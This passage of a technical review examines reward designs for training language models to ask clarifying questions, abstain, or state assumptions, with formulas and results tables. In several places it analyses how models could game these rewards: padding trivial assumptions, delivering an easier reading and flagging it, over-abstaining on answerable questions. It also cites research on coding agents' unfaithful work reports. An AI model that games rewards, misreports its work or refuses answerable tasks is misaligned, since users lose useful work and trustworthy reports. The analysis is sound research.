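Here $n_{\text{hit}}$ and $n_{\text{miss}}$ count the two kinds of question, $B$ is the set of gaps in the task, and $B_{\text{found}}$ is the set of gaps the agent found. The reward doesn't depend on whether the agent completes the task correctly.

An agent that never asks earns a reward of 0, so it has a strong reason to ask. In a task with four gaps, a question that finds a new one adds $0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55$ to the reward, and one that doesn't subtracts 0.1. A question therefore raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new gap.

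Suppose one agent asks five questions and finds three of the four gaps, while another asks ten and finds all four.

| | Five questions, three gaps | Ten questions, four gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant questions | 3 × 0.3 = 0.90 | 4 × 0.3 = 1.20 |
| Irrelevant questions | 2 × −0.1 = −0.20 | 6 × −0.1 = −0.60 |
| Share of gaps found | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| **Reward** | **1.45** | **1.60** |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.40 |
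| Recall | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| **Ask-F1** | **0.67** | **0.57** |

The second agent gets the higher reward, and the first gets the higher Ask-F1. If the first agent went on to find the fourth gap, its reward would rise even if it asked five more irrelevant questions along the way, but two would be enough to cancel the gain in Ask-F1. Giving the second agent a higher reward makes some sense, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass a HiL-Bench task. But an agent that asks only three questions, all of them relevant, gets a reward of 1.65, which is higher than the second agent's, even though the three-question agent leaves a gap open and will fail the task.

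The model that matches questions to gaps also influences what the agent learns. It credits each question with at most one gap and treats very broad questions as irrelevant, so an agent that asks about two gaps in one question is rewarded for only one. This encourages agents to send separate questions, though a busy user might prefer a single message that covers everything.

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, with LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. They trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 coding tasks, and held out 30 tasks of each kind for testing. Their results were as follows:

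| | Before training | Trained on the other kind of task | Trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask-F1, database tasks | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| Ask-F1, coding tasks | 4% | 12% | 21% |
| Passed, database tasks | 11% | not stated | 24% |
| Passed, coding tasks | 1% | not stated | 7% |

The numbers in the middle column were read from labels on a chart. The pass rates are the most convincing part because the reward didn't include them, but they are still low and the test was small. One percent of 30 tasks is less than one task, so the rates must either be averages over repeated runs or cover more tasks than the stated 30.

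Training on the other kind of task produced a bit less than half the improvement in Ask-F1. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve, and didn't just pick up habits that suit one kind of task. It may also have become more willing to ask in general. Precision and recall both rose, which suggests it didn't just ask more questions at random. But every training and test task had gaps, so the model could safely assume that something was missing.

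### Questions that matter and that a user can answer

HiL-Bench rewards questions about every gap equally, however important the gap is. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) instead reward questions for two qualities: whether the information they ask for usually helps with the task, and whether the user could provide it. They trained CLARITI, a small model that writes questions about a vague software issue. CLARITI asks all its questions at once, a simulated user answers them from the full issue, and a separate coding agent then works on the issue.

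To find out which information helps, they took 112 SWE-bench issues that developers had rated as badly underspecified and sorted the missing information into six categories. GPT-5 then rewrote complete issues to remove some of these categories, and a coding agent attempted 700 of the rewritten issues without asking any questions. It solved 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% when it had the full issues.

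Models were then fitted to predict success from the categories present in an issue. Shapley values divide a prediction among its inputs by averaging how much each input adds to different combinations of the others. Error information, such as an error message, had the largest weight (0.340), followed by implementation details (0.184), software versions (0.163), steps to reproduce the problem (0.143), expected behavior (0.105) and external references (0.065).

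These weights are fairly uncertain. Their confidence intervals overlap, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe the order only as a trend. The weights also use the absolute size of each contribution, so a category whose presence predicted failure would count as valuable. The predictive models were right more than 80% of the time, against the paper's baseline of 52%. But if the agent solved only 23.7% of these issues, always predicting failure would have been right 76% of the time.

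The paper also argues that the most commonly missing information isn't the most useful, but its table and text are inconsistent about which information is most commonly missing. In the table, error information was missing from 65% of the issues and expected behavior from 33%, while the text reverses these figures. If the table is right, error information is both the most often missing and the most useful. Software versions support the argument either way, since they were missing from only 3% of the issues but received the third-largest weight.

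The second quality is answerability. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 Nano wrote questions about 500 shortened issues, and GPT-5 labeled a question answerable if the full issue contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Answerable questions tended to ask for things a user can see or copy. "Share the stack trace" (the list of function calls leading to an error) is answerable, but "What is the middleware execution order?" usually isn't. The full issue is only a rough guide to what a user knows, because its writer may know much more than they included.

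CLARITI's reward is the average of four scores:

$$r = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(r_{\text{new}} + r_{\text{diverse}} + r_{\text{answerable}} + r_{\text{relevant}}\right)$$

The first is the share of questions that the shortened issue doesn't already answer. The second is the share that are neither generic nor repetitive, the third is the share that the full issue can answer, and the fourth is the average weight of the categories the questions ask about. A set of questions that scores below 0.5 on either of the first two measures gets no credit for the later ones. Without this rule, a model could score well on the third measure by asking about things the user had already said.

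Because these are shares and averages, covering more gaps doesn't in itself raise the reward. Suppose the model asks only for the error message and gets full marks on the first three scores. Its reward is $(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.340)/4 = 0.835$. If it adds an equally good question about the software version, the average weight falls and the reward drops to 0.813, whereas HiL-Bench's reward would rise by at least 0.3. The pressure to ask less can't have been very strong, since the average number of questions rose from 1.5 to 3.0 during reinforcement learning.

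Vijayvargiya and colleagues could have rewarded CLARITI directly for the coding agent's success, but each set of questions would then have required a full run of up to 30 steps. They used the agent's success only in the final test, on 250 issues from projects that were not in the training data.

| Who asked | Issues solved | Answerable questions | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | | |
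| GPT-5 Nano | 29.6% | 33.9% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 36.9% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 37.3% | 3.0 |
| CLARITI before reinforcement learning | 24.2% | 38.2% | 1.5 |
| CLARITI without the answerability score | 24.4% | 34.1% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without the relevance score | 32.0% | 39.0% | 2.2 |
| Nobody, but with the full issue | 41.6% | | |

CLARITI, which has only 8 billion parameters, matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. The reduction in questions matters more than its 1.2-point lead, which amounts to three issues. CLARITI recovered 75% of the performance lost to missing information, compared with 69% for GPT-5. About 26% of CLARITI's questions were about errors, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. In one case, where GPT-5 asked only questions the user couldn't answer, CLARITI asked none.

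Although CLARITI's reward included an answerability score, the user could answer only 37% of its questions, or roughly one per issue, and that share was no higher than before reinforcement learning. Removing the score cut success to 24.4%, which Vijayvargiya and colleagues attribute to unanswerable questions cluttering the coding agent's instructions. But GPT-5 Nano had about the same share of answerable questions, asked twice as many questions in total, and still reached 29.6%. Something else probably contributed to the drop, perhaps chance differences between training runs.

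### How much the reply helps

CLARITI's weights describe what usually helps across many issues. CIGAsk measures how much a particular reply helped. With it, Li and colleagues continued training the two fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models that had asked no questions. The method uses reinforcement learning and rewards each question by its *counterfactual information gain*:

$$\text{IG}_t = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h_t) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h_t \setminus u_t)$$

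Here $y^*$ is the correct answer, $h_t$ is the conversation up to and including the user's reply $u_t$, and $h_t \setminus u_t$ is the same conversation without that reply. $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a frozen reference model assigns to the correct answer. The method clips the gain to the range −0.5 to 2 and multiplies it by 0.3.

In one example, a user asked for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table had figures for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked, "Could you provide more context?", got the question restated, and gave the wrong number. The CIGAsk model asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019, and answered correctly. Suppose the reference model gave the right answer a probability of 0.4 before the reply and 0.8 after it. The gain would be $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ and the reward about 0.21. A reply that left the probability at 0.4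 would get no reward.

Asking whether the user will open the monthly report in Excel or Google Sheets would earn nothing, since the gain concerns the answer. *InfoPO* (2026) uses a related reward, based on how much the user's reply changes what the model is about to do. The paper discusses the risk that a model could exploit this reward with broad questions, because a long reply may change the model's plans without supplying the missing information. CIGAsk's simulated user provides some protection because it is instructed to give one detail at a time and to push back on vague questions.

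Information gain can only score a question that the model has asked. CIGAsk therefore adds a second reward that depends on whether the dataset labels the user's request as ambiguous:

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

GRPO compares attempts at the same request, so only the differences within each row matter. Asking raises the reward by 0.6 on an ambiguous request and lowers it by 0.3 on a clear one, so before any scaling, the incentive to ask when the request is ambiguous is twice the incentive not to ask when it is clear. A third reward scores the final answer.

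Li and colleagues removed parts of the method and tested the 7B model on 1,952 questions from PACIFIC. Answer scores are F1 out of 100.

| Version | Answer score | Answer score when it asked | Asked, ambiguous | Asked, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.5 | 76.8 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Without information gain | 74.4 | 70.0 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Without the ambiguity reward | 73.6 | 73.3 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
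| Without either | 68.3 | 65.7 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Information gain from the model in training | 60.7 | 35.9 | 23.3% | 9.8% |

The ambiguity reward mostly determines how often the model asks, because CIGAsk compares each question's information gain only with the gains of other questions about the same request. This makes better questions more likely at the expense of worse ones, but on average it doesn't favor asking over answering. The last row supports using a frozen reference model. If the model in training calculates its own information gain, the reward changes as the model changes. All these results come from single training runs, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

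The full method still asks many unneeded questions. Only 16% of the requests in PACIFIC are ambiguous. If that share holds in the test set, about 61% of the model's clarifying questions were about clear requests. Gemma 2 9B, trained the same way, did much better, asking on 81.3% of ambiguous requests and only 3.1% of clear ones. The balance between missed and unneeded questions seems to depend heavily on the starting model.

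Li and colleagues also tried the Qwen model on NQ Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google, and it asked for clarification on only 9.4% of them. They present this as evidence that the model doesn't ask too often. But AmbigQA's questions come from the same source, and many of them are ambiguous, so the low rate could equally mean that the model misses ambiguities unlike the ones in PACIFIC.

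The reward also depends on the simulated user giving the right reply, because a good question followed by a wrong reply can go unrewarded or even lower the reward. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-3B as the simulated user, the answer score fell to 67.7. In a check of eight cases, the smaller model's reply matched the intended meaning only once. For example, it answered "Fiscal Year 2019" when the user meant the change from the first quarter to the second. Qwen2.5-7B got all eight cases right, and training with it worked nearly as well as with GPT-4o.

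Information gain also looks only one question ahead, so the first of two replies that are useful only together earns almost nothing. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, address this by mapping out possible conversations before training. At each point in a conversation, a strong language model that can see the missing information proposes several questions, and a simulated user answers them. A question $e$ that obtains new information earns

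$$R(e) = Q(e) + \alpha \min(|\Delta_e|,\, \delta_{\max})$$

Here $|\Delta_e|$ is the number of missing details the question obtains, $\delta_{\max}$ caps the credit for them, and $\alpha$ sets their weight. $Q(e)$ is the average final result of conversations continuing from there, minus a penalty for each turn. A question that obtains nothing gets the average $Q$ at that point in the conversation, minus the penalty for one turn. Training then compares questions asked at the same point, so a useful question no longer gets the same credit as a redundant one later in the conversation.

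The seven models Zhang and colleagues tested asked a question on fewer than 11% of underspecified queries. After training, Qwen3.5-27B obtained missing information on more than 88% of them, without over-asking on the complete queries in the test.

### Letting another model judge

*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) uses Claude Sonnet 4 to judge clarifying questions, rather than comparing them with a list of gaps or a correct answer. The model being trained writes its reasoning and its question between special markers. It gets a reward of up to 1 for using the markers correctly and another 1 if Claude judges the question to be good. The first reward is supposed to teach it when to ask, and the second what to ask. Claude considers whether the question is relevant, clear, specific, connected to the conversation and constructive.

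The reward doesn't really teach the model when to ask. Under its instructions, the judge gives 0 to a response with no question, and at best partial credit to one that uses only one of the two kinds of marker. A model that proceeds with a clear request therefore scores lower than one that asks a well-phrased but needless question. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that nothing penalises unnecessary questions. The training data wouldn't correct this either, because the researchers kept only conversations that succeeded through clarification.

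Even so, the method worked well on simulated bookings of hotels, restaurants, trains and taxis:

| Qwen2.5-7B | Bookings completed | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 25.6% | 8.12 |
| Imitation of example conversations | 28.8% | 7.32 |
| DPO | 45.7% | 5.92 |
| SpeakRL | 46.2% | 5.82 |

Conversations became shorter, so any needless questions added fewer turns than the model saved elsewhere. But the training conversations and the test goals came from the same part of one dataset, and booking tasks usually involve many details to settle. Late in training, the model planned in its reasoning to confirm travel plans "to avoid any mix-ups", a reason for asking that would apply to almost any booking.

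The half-point lead over DPO is well within the variation between test runs. The DPO training paired successful conversations that included clarifying questions with unsuccessful ones that had the same goals but no clarifying questions. At least on this test, scoring the quality of each question added little.

### What the methods must know in advance

All of these methods need information that ordinary training tasks usually lack:

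| Method | Needed for each training task | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| HiL-Bench | A list of the gaps and their answers | People to plant and check the gaps |
| CLARITI | A complete version of the issue | A study of which information helps |
| CIGAsk | The correct answer, the intended meaning and an ambiguity label | A simulated user that replies accurately |
| *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* | A complete query, divided into goals and details | A strong model to propose questions |
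| SpeakRL | A conversation with an ambiguity in it | A model to judge the questions |

HiL-Bench's list takes the most work to produce, because domain experts planted the gaps and independent reviewers checked each task five or six times. The methods used by CLARITI and by Zhang and colleagues are easier to extend because a language model can remove details from a complete request. But suitable requests may be rare. Zhang and colleagues kept 4,930 of more than 100,000 queries to a commercial assistant, after discarding greetings, unsafe requests, messages that needed earlier context and queries with too little detail. The gaps a model creates also may not resemble those that people leave.

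CIGAsk's ambiguity labels may be harder to obtain than its correct answers, since people disagree about what is ambiguous. Li and colleagues suggest estimating ambiguity from how much a model's answers vary. This could work for some data, but in Lee and colleagues' tests, such methods labeled nearly every factual question ambiguous. Training on those labels would reward the model for asking for clarification almost every time.

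An ordinary coding task has an instruction and hidden tests. The tests check for one reading of the instruction, but they don't include an explanation that a simulated user could give, or indicate whether the instruction was ambiguous. Repaired benchmarks, such as the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Dan and colleagues fixed, could provide some of this missing information. The original instruction could serve as the underspecified version, the statement they added as the user's answer, and the repaired instruction as a matching clear task on which the model should lose reward for asking. Another advantage is that the gaps in the original instructions occurred naturally.

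A list of gaps is unlikely to be complete, however. Suppose an agent asks when `is_following_end` should be true, but nobody has noticed that the instruction leaves this open. HiL-Bench's reward would subtract 0.1 for the question, and CLARITI's would count it as unanswerable if the full issue didn't mention this either. SpeakRL's judge could still reward the question, because it doesn't need the answer to score it. For the same reason, it can also reward questions that nobody needed to ask.

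## What can be rewarded when nobody is there to answer?

Simulated users and lists of gaps take a lot of work to build. It would be simpler to keep single-turn training and change what earns a reward, so that a model could score well on an unclear task without a lucky guess.

### Why a fixed credit doesn't work

The obvious change is to give a fixed credit $r$, between 0 and 1, to any response that asks a question or declines to answer. Let $p$ be the model's best chance of passing the checker if it attempts the task. An attempt earns $p$ on average, so training favors asking or declining whenever $p < r$.

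With $r = 0.5$, the model makes two mistakes. It keeps guessing at the customer report because its best guess passes 60% of the time, and it declines a clear but difficult task that it would solve 30% of the time. Raising $r$ to 0.7 makes the model ask what "inactive" means, but it also makes the model decline every clear task that it would solve less than 70% of the time. Because the model stops practicing those tasks, it may never get better at them.

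No value of $r$ solves the problem, because a low $p$ can come from an unclear instruction or from a lack of skill. The credit has to depend on whether the task is unclear, or on whether the response correctly says what is missing.

### Crediting only unclear tasks

Li and colleagues, who reveal a mathematics or coding problem to the model one piece at a time, know which problems are unsolvable because they withhold some of the pieces themselves. The reward depends only on the model's last response:

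$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every piece arrived and the answer is correct} \\ 1 & \text{if a piece never arrived and the model abstains} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The pieces arrive on schedule whatever the model writes, so asking for one wouldn't help. To abstain, the model only has to write "Abstain", without saying what is missing.

The training curriculum starts with whole problems, then splits them into two pieces and adds another piece, up to five, each time the model's recent reward reaches 80% of its reward on whole problems. Starting with long conversations would give the model few correct answers to learn from. With the curriculum, Qwen3-1.7B kept 71.9% of its whole-problem accuracy when problems arrived in pieces, compared with 63.2% when training used a random number of pieces from the start.

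The model never sees which problems are unsolvable, so it can still abstain too often. Suppose a share $m$ of the training conversations have a piece missing and the model can't tell which ones. Always abstaining earns $m$, and always answering earns $(1-m)p$. Abstaining is better if

$$m > \frac{p}{1+p}$$

For a model that solves 60% of the complete problems, the threshold is 37.5%. Li and colleagues varied the share for Qwen3-1.7B:

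| Share of conversations with a piece missing | Whole-problem accuracy kept when problems arrive in pieces | Unsolvable problems recognized |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 20% | 70.8% | 69.5% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 40% | 47.1% | 80.3% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

After training with a 10% share, the model solved 60.0% of mathematics problems and 22.9% of coding problems in pieces. Those rates put the thresholds at about 38% and 19%, roughly where accuracy falls. At 50%, the model recognizes nearly every unsolvable problem mainly because it abstains from so many problems of both kinds.

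### Crediting a correct account of what is missing

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, penalize needless abstention and also check the model's explanation. One of their questions gives an equation for $x$ and asks for $x^2 + y$, but never defines $y$. A model that says "I don't know" and points out that $y$ is undefined should earn more than one that says "I don't know" and asks about something irrelevant. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards are:

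| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | |
| Wrong or made-up answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with a wrong explanation | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |

A small language model checks the explanation by comparing it with a reference.

Suppose the model has a 30% chance of answering correctly if the question is answerable, and an 80% chance of correctly explaining what is missing if it isn't. Saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable question then earns $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.86$ on average. The model should abstain only if it is at least 60% sure that the question is unanswerable, compared with 26% if there were no penalty. With the penalty, a model that has no idea what is missing needs to be 81% sure, so the reward favors abstaining most when the model can explain why it is abstaining.

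Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B, a small open model, first on example responses and then with GRPO. About 30% of the questions in the second stage were unanswerable. They also varied the penalty:

| Training | Answerable: correct | Answerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: also explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
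| No penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% | 50.4% |
| Penalty of 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

Without a penalty, the model wrongly said "I don't know" to more than a third of the answerable questions, much as the arithmetic predicts. As the last row shows, even the model trained with the penalty got ten percentage points fewer of the answerable questions right than the model trained without unanswerable ones. Liang and colleagues say the method preserves performance on answerable questions, which is true compared with the untrained model.

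Removing the credit for explanations had a fairly small effect, lowering the share of unanswerable questions that the model explained correctly from 55.1% to 50.2%. Imitating the examples mattered much more. Without that first stage, the share was 8.5%. Liang and colleagues left out questions whose meaning is unclear, so the results cover underspecified tasks, not ambiguous ones.

### Ranking the possible responses

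A model can often do more than say what is missing. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, rank five kinds of response in a method they call ACA-RL. In one of their problems, Olivia scores 29 in a contest with ten questions, but the problem doesn't say how many points a right answer adds or a wrong one subtracts. The examples below illustrate the ranking:

| Response | Reward | Example |
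|---|---|---|
| Asks for the missing information | 1.0 | "How many points is each answer worth?" |
| Gives a conditional answer | 0.6 | "If a right answer adds $a$ and a wrong one subtracts $b$, she got $(29 + 10b)/(a + b)$ right." |
| Abstains | 0.3 | "The problem doesn't give enough information." |
| Flags an assumption | −0.3 | "Assuming 5 points for a right answer and −2 for a wrong one, she got 7 right." |
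| Makes a silent assumption | −1.0 | "She got 7 right." |

Tong and colleagues made 120,000 training problems of this kind by removing or altering a condition in complete ones. A GPT-based judge sorted each response into one of the five categories. About 30% of the training problems had something missing.

They tested the models on 274 other problems that people had checked, using the same categories with scores of 100, 75, 50, 25 and 0. The average scores were:

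| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.8 | 29.2 | 3.3 |
| Reward for correct answers to complete problems | 8.7 | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| Reward for correct answers or "I don't know" | 48.7 | 49.4 | 51.3 |
| ACA-RL | 51.7 | 57.2 | 53.6 |

On average, the ACA-RL models scored only a little above 50, the score a model would get by abstaining on every problem. Tong and colleagues found that questions and conditional answers gradually replaced some abstentions during training, which the averages don't show. Still, the models evidently learned to abstain much more easily than to do something more useful.

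The second row is also good evidence that training with ordinary checkers teaches models to guess. The Qwen models were first trained to imitate example responses to incomplete problems, and reinforcement learning on complete problems then undid most of what they had learned. This effect is larger than the one Li and colleagues measured. Llama, which was not trained on such examples, started near zero and barely changed.

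In most comparisons, ACA-RL harmed ordinary problem-solving less than the simpler "I don't know" reward did. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B scored 91.5% with ACA-RL, 88.0% with the simpler reward and 93.9% when trained only on complete problems. The share of incomplete problems mattered, as it did in the curriculum. In a shorter run, raising it from 30% to 50% lowered the GSM8K score from 90.1% to 82.1%.

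Asking earns the highest reward, but each training episode ends as soon as the model asks. The model therefore never practices using a reply, which Tong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

### Answering every reading

An ambiguous request needs neither a question nor an abstention if the model can answer each reading. Saparina and Lapata reward this with two formulas. Let $A$ be the set of correct answers, one for each reading, and $P$ the set of answers the model gives. $M$ is the best one-to-one matching between them, and $\text{sim}(p, a)$ measures how well a matched pair agrees:

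$$R_{\text{ambiguous}} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{(p,a) \in M} \text{sim}(p, a), \qquad R_{\text{clear}} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(p,a) \in M} \text{sim}(p, a)$$

The first is recall and the second is precision. For database queries, the similarity is 1 if two queries return the same result and 0 otherwise.

For the customer report, delivering both versions earns a reward of 1 and delivering only the 90-day version earns 0.5. If the request had defined "inactive", adding the closed-account version would lower the reward from 1 to 0.5. The training data must contain a correct answer for each reading, but it doesn't need explanations or clarifying questions. Disagreement among annotators makes ambiguity hard to label, but Saparina and Lapata point out that it can also provide the different answers this training needs.

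Researchers trained Qwen3 4B on AMBROSIA with a variant of GRPO. The table shows the share of ambiguous questions for which each model found every reading, and each model's precision on the clear questions.

| Model | Every reading found | Precision, clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort, prompted | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, prompted | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, imitating correct responses | 58.8% | 74.7% |
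| Qwen3 4B, trained with the two rewards | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| The same, with the original mix of questions | 9.2% | 81.7% |

GPT-5.4 had no special training for these questions, so the comparison with it shows the value of training more than a difference in ability. AmbiQT, which Saparina and Lapata used only for testing, is a fairer benchmark. The reward-trained model found every reading for 49.1% of AmbiQT questions, compared with 9.1% for the model trained by imitation and 38.2% for a much larger Qwen model that was only prompted.

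The last row of the table shows how much the training mix matters. About 30% of AMBROSIA's training questions are ambiguous, but Saparina and Lapata repeated those questions until there were three ambiguous ones for every clear one. If a model can't tell the two kinds apart and each ambiguous question has two readings, then with the original mix, giving one answer earns an average of $0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 1 = 0.85$ and giving two earns $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65$. With the new mix, one answer earns 0.625 and two earn 0.875. To do better, the model has to learn to distinguish the two kinds of question, and until then the mix determines whether it gives too few answers or too many.

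On Abg-CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, the trained model gave too many answers. For clear questions, its answers included the correct one 90.9% of the time, but its precision was only 40.7%, which suggests that it typically gave more than two answers when only one was correct. Saparina and Lapata argue that listing extra readings is safer than silently choosing the wrong one. That is reasonable for short answers, but less so for reports that a user has to open and compare.

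### How to credit a flagged assumption

Flagged assumptions are harder to reward. A checker that only runs the code misses the note explaining the model's choice. ACA-RL does evaluate the response, and it scores a flagged assumption higher than a silent one but lower than abstaining. That ranking makes sense for the contest problem, where any number of points is as good as another, but less so for the customer report, where a 90-day version with a note can be more useful to the user than a question and is certainly more useful than no report.

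No published experiment seems to have trained models to flag assumptions in work like the customer report, so we have to use reasoning and related evidence to work out what a reward for flagging them would need.

First, the grader needs to see both the note and the work. If the note says that the report uses 90 days but the code filters on closed accounts, the reader is worse off than with no note. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if an evaluator credits an agent's claims without checking the records, it rewards the report instead of the work, and training on its feedback may reinforce false claims. The agent's own account is also not enough to find what it left out. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked questions about the state of 37 coding tasks, including failed attempts and unresolved risks.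 Readers with the full record could answer 92.7% of the questions, but readers with only the agent's reports could answer 52.0%.

The grader also needs a list of the plausible readings and tests for each. It could then give 1 to a report that matches the intended reading, and $1 - d$ to a report that matches another plausible reading if its note correctly identifies that reading, where $d$ is the value lost when a report needs correction. Everything else would get 0. With $d = 0.1$, a 90-day report scores 0.96 on average with a note and 0.6 without one. These scores equal the average value of each report to a user who reliably reads notes.

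A simpler reward would be easy to exploit. If the grader gave 0.1 for every stated assumption, the model could list twelve trivial ones, such as "monthly" meaning once a month or the user being able to open a spreadsheet, and earn 1.2, more than it would for a correct report. Crediting only assumptions about real gaps wouldn't be enough, because a longer list is more likely to include one. The over-listing on Abg-CoQA shows that models can pad their responses even when the reward penalizes padding on clear questions.

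A small penalty for each stated assumption, say 0.05, would help. Under the reward with tests for each reading, a note gains 0.9 when the model's guess is wrong, so it is worth adding only if the chance of a wrong guess is above about 5.6%. For the meaning of "inactive", that chance is easily above the threshold. A note about the spreadsheet program gains nothing because no plausible reading depends on it.

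Even this reward has a loophole. Suppose the model can always produce the closed-account version, but gets the 90-day version right only half the time because it has to combine several tables. Flagging the closed-account reading then earns $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.94$, and flagging the 90-day reading earns half of 0.96, or 0.48, before any penalty for the note. The model would learn to deliver the easier version and flag it, although most users want the other one. The reward is calculated as if a correction always led to the right report, but here a correction to the 90-day version would fail half the time. To close the loophole, the grader would have to make the model produce the corrected version too, and training would no longer be single-turn.

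### What people do with stated assumptions

The user also has to notice a flagged assumption. If each question and each correction carries a penalty of 0.1, at least 83% of the users who meant closed accounts must notice the note for flagging the 90-day reading to be better than asking.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, the agent worked out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six runs it couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed they didn't live in Washington State. The information was in a long record of the agent's steps,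 so a short note might have worked better.

The third study tested an improved display, closer to a note, that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Participants judged whether the agent's answers were correct, half of the time with this display and half with the ordinary record.

| | Ordinary record | Requirements and assumptions listed |
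|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The published averages imply that the new display improved accuracy slightly by preventing two rejections of correct answers, and that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The new display also made them more confident when they were wrong. One participant accepted a result partly because the assumptions "make sense to me".

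The study doesn't show how well assumptions work by themselves, because the new display also included links, highlights and green check marks beside the requirements, any of which could have raised confidence. Participants were also checking answers to questions they hadn't asked. Someone who knows what they meant by "inactive" should find it easier to spot the wrong definition. Several participants thought the assumptions would be more useful in everyday work.

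One participant wanted the assumptions listed in order of importance, which would help a reader find the one about "inactive". Two were suspicious of a very short or empty list because they thought it was probably leaving something out. If people like these two graded the responses, a model could learn to add trivial assumptions to look thorough.

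## Do the learned habits hold up with real people?

Most training and testing so far relies on a simulated user who knows the answer, gives it in full and never tires of questions. Real users may ignore the question, give only part of the answer, or not know it. Several studies have compared simulated users with people, mostly to check how well the simulated ones work for testing agents. Less research has looked at how simulated users affect training.

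### How people answer

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people, who played the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, with 31 simulated users who dealt with the same agent. The people wrote less and gave information more gradually. Of their messages, 29% were three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. In one task, the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, and the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". That conversation took eight turns, while GPT-4o, playing the same customer in full sentences, needed three.

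The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. It succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people than with real people, but Zhou and colleagues think this is because those models had trouble following the task instructions. People considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the checker marked as failures, though some may not have noticed an error in the database.

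Simulated users represent some people better than others. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026) found that an agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Success rates with a simulated user differed from those with real users by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. They also report that simulation underestimates agents on the hardest tasks. However, they defined the hardest tasks as those the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, so it would probably have done better on them in any new set of runs.

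Ask2Decide, the benchmark in *From Questions to Decisions*, controls exactly what the user, called the operator, knows. Its 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or assigning nurses, come with incomplete records, and a solver scores each missing fact $h$ by

$$\Delta_h = \min_x \max\{\ell(x;\theta),\ \ell(x;\theta_h)\}$$

Here $\theta$ is the planning problem without the fact and $\theta_h$ is the problem with it. The loss $\ell$ is 1 if plan $x$ can't be carried out. Otherwise, it is the fraction by which $x$ falls short of the best plan, capped at 1. $\Delta_h$ is the worst-case loss of the safest plan an agent can make without knowing whether the fact holds. Unlike the value of information, it can be calculated without probabilities.

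In one task, an agent plans rides for two vehicles. The operator knows that vehicle 1 must return by 10:00, not 11:40 as recorded, and this fact has a $\Delta_h$ of 0.353. The operator also knows that vehicle 2 must return by 10:40, which sounds just as important but has a $\Delta_h$ of 0 because the best plan already meets that deadline. A 25-minute limit on each ride makes no difference by itself, but its $\Delta_h$ is 0.141 once the agent has the other facts.

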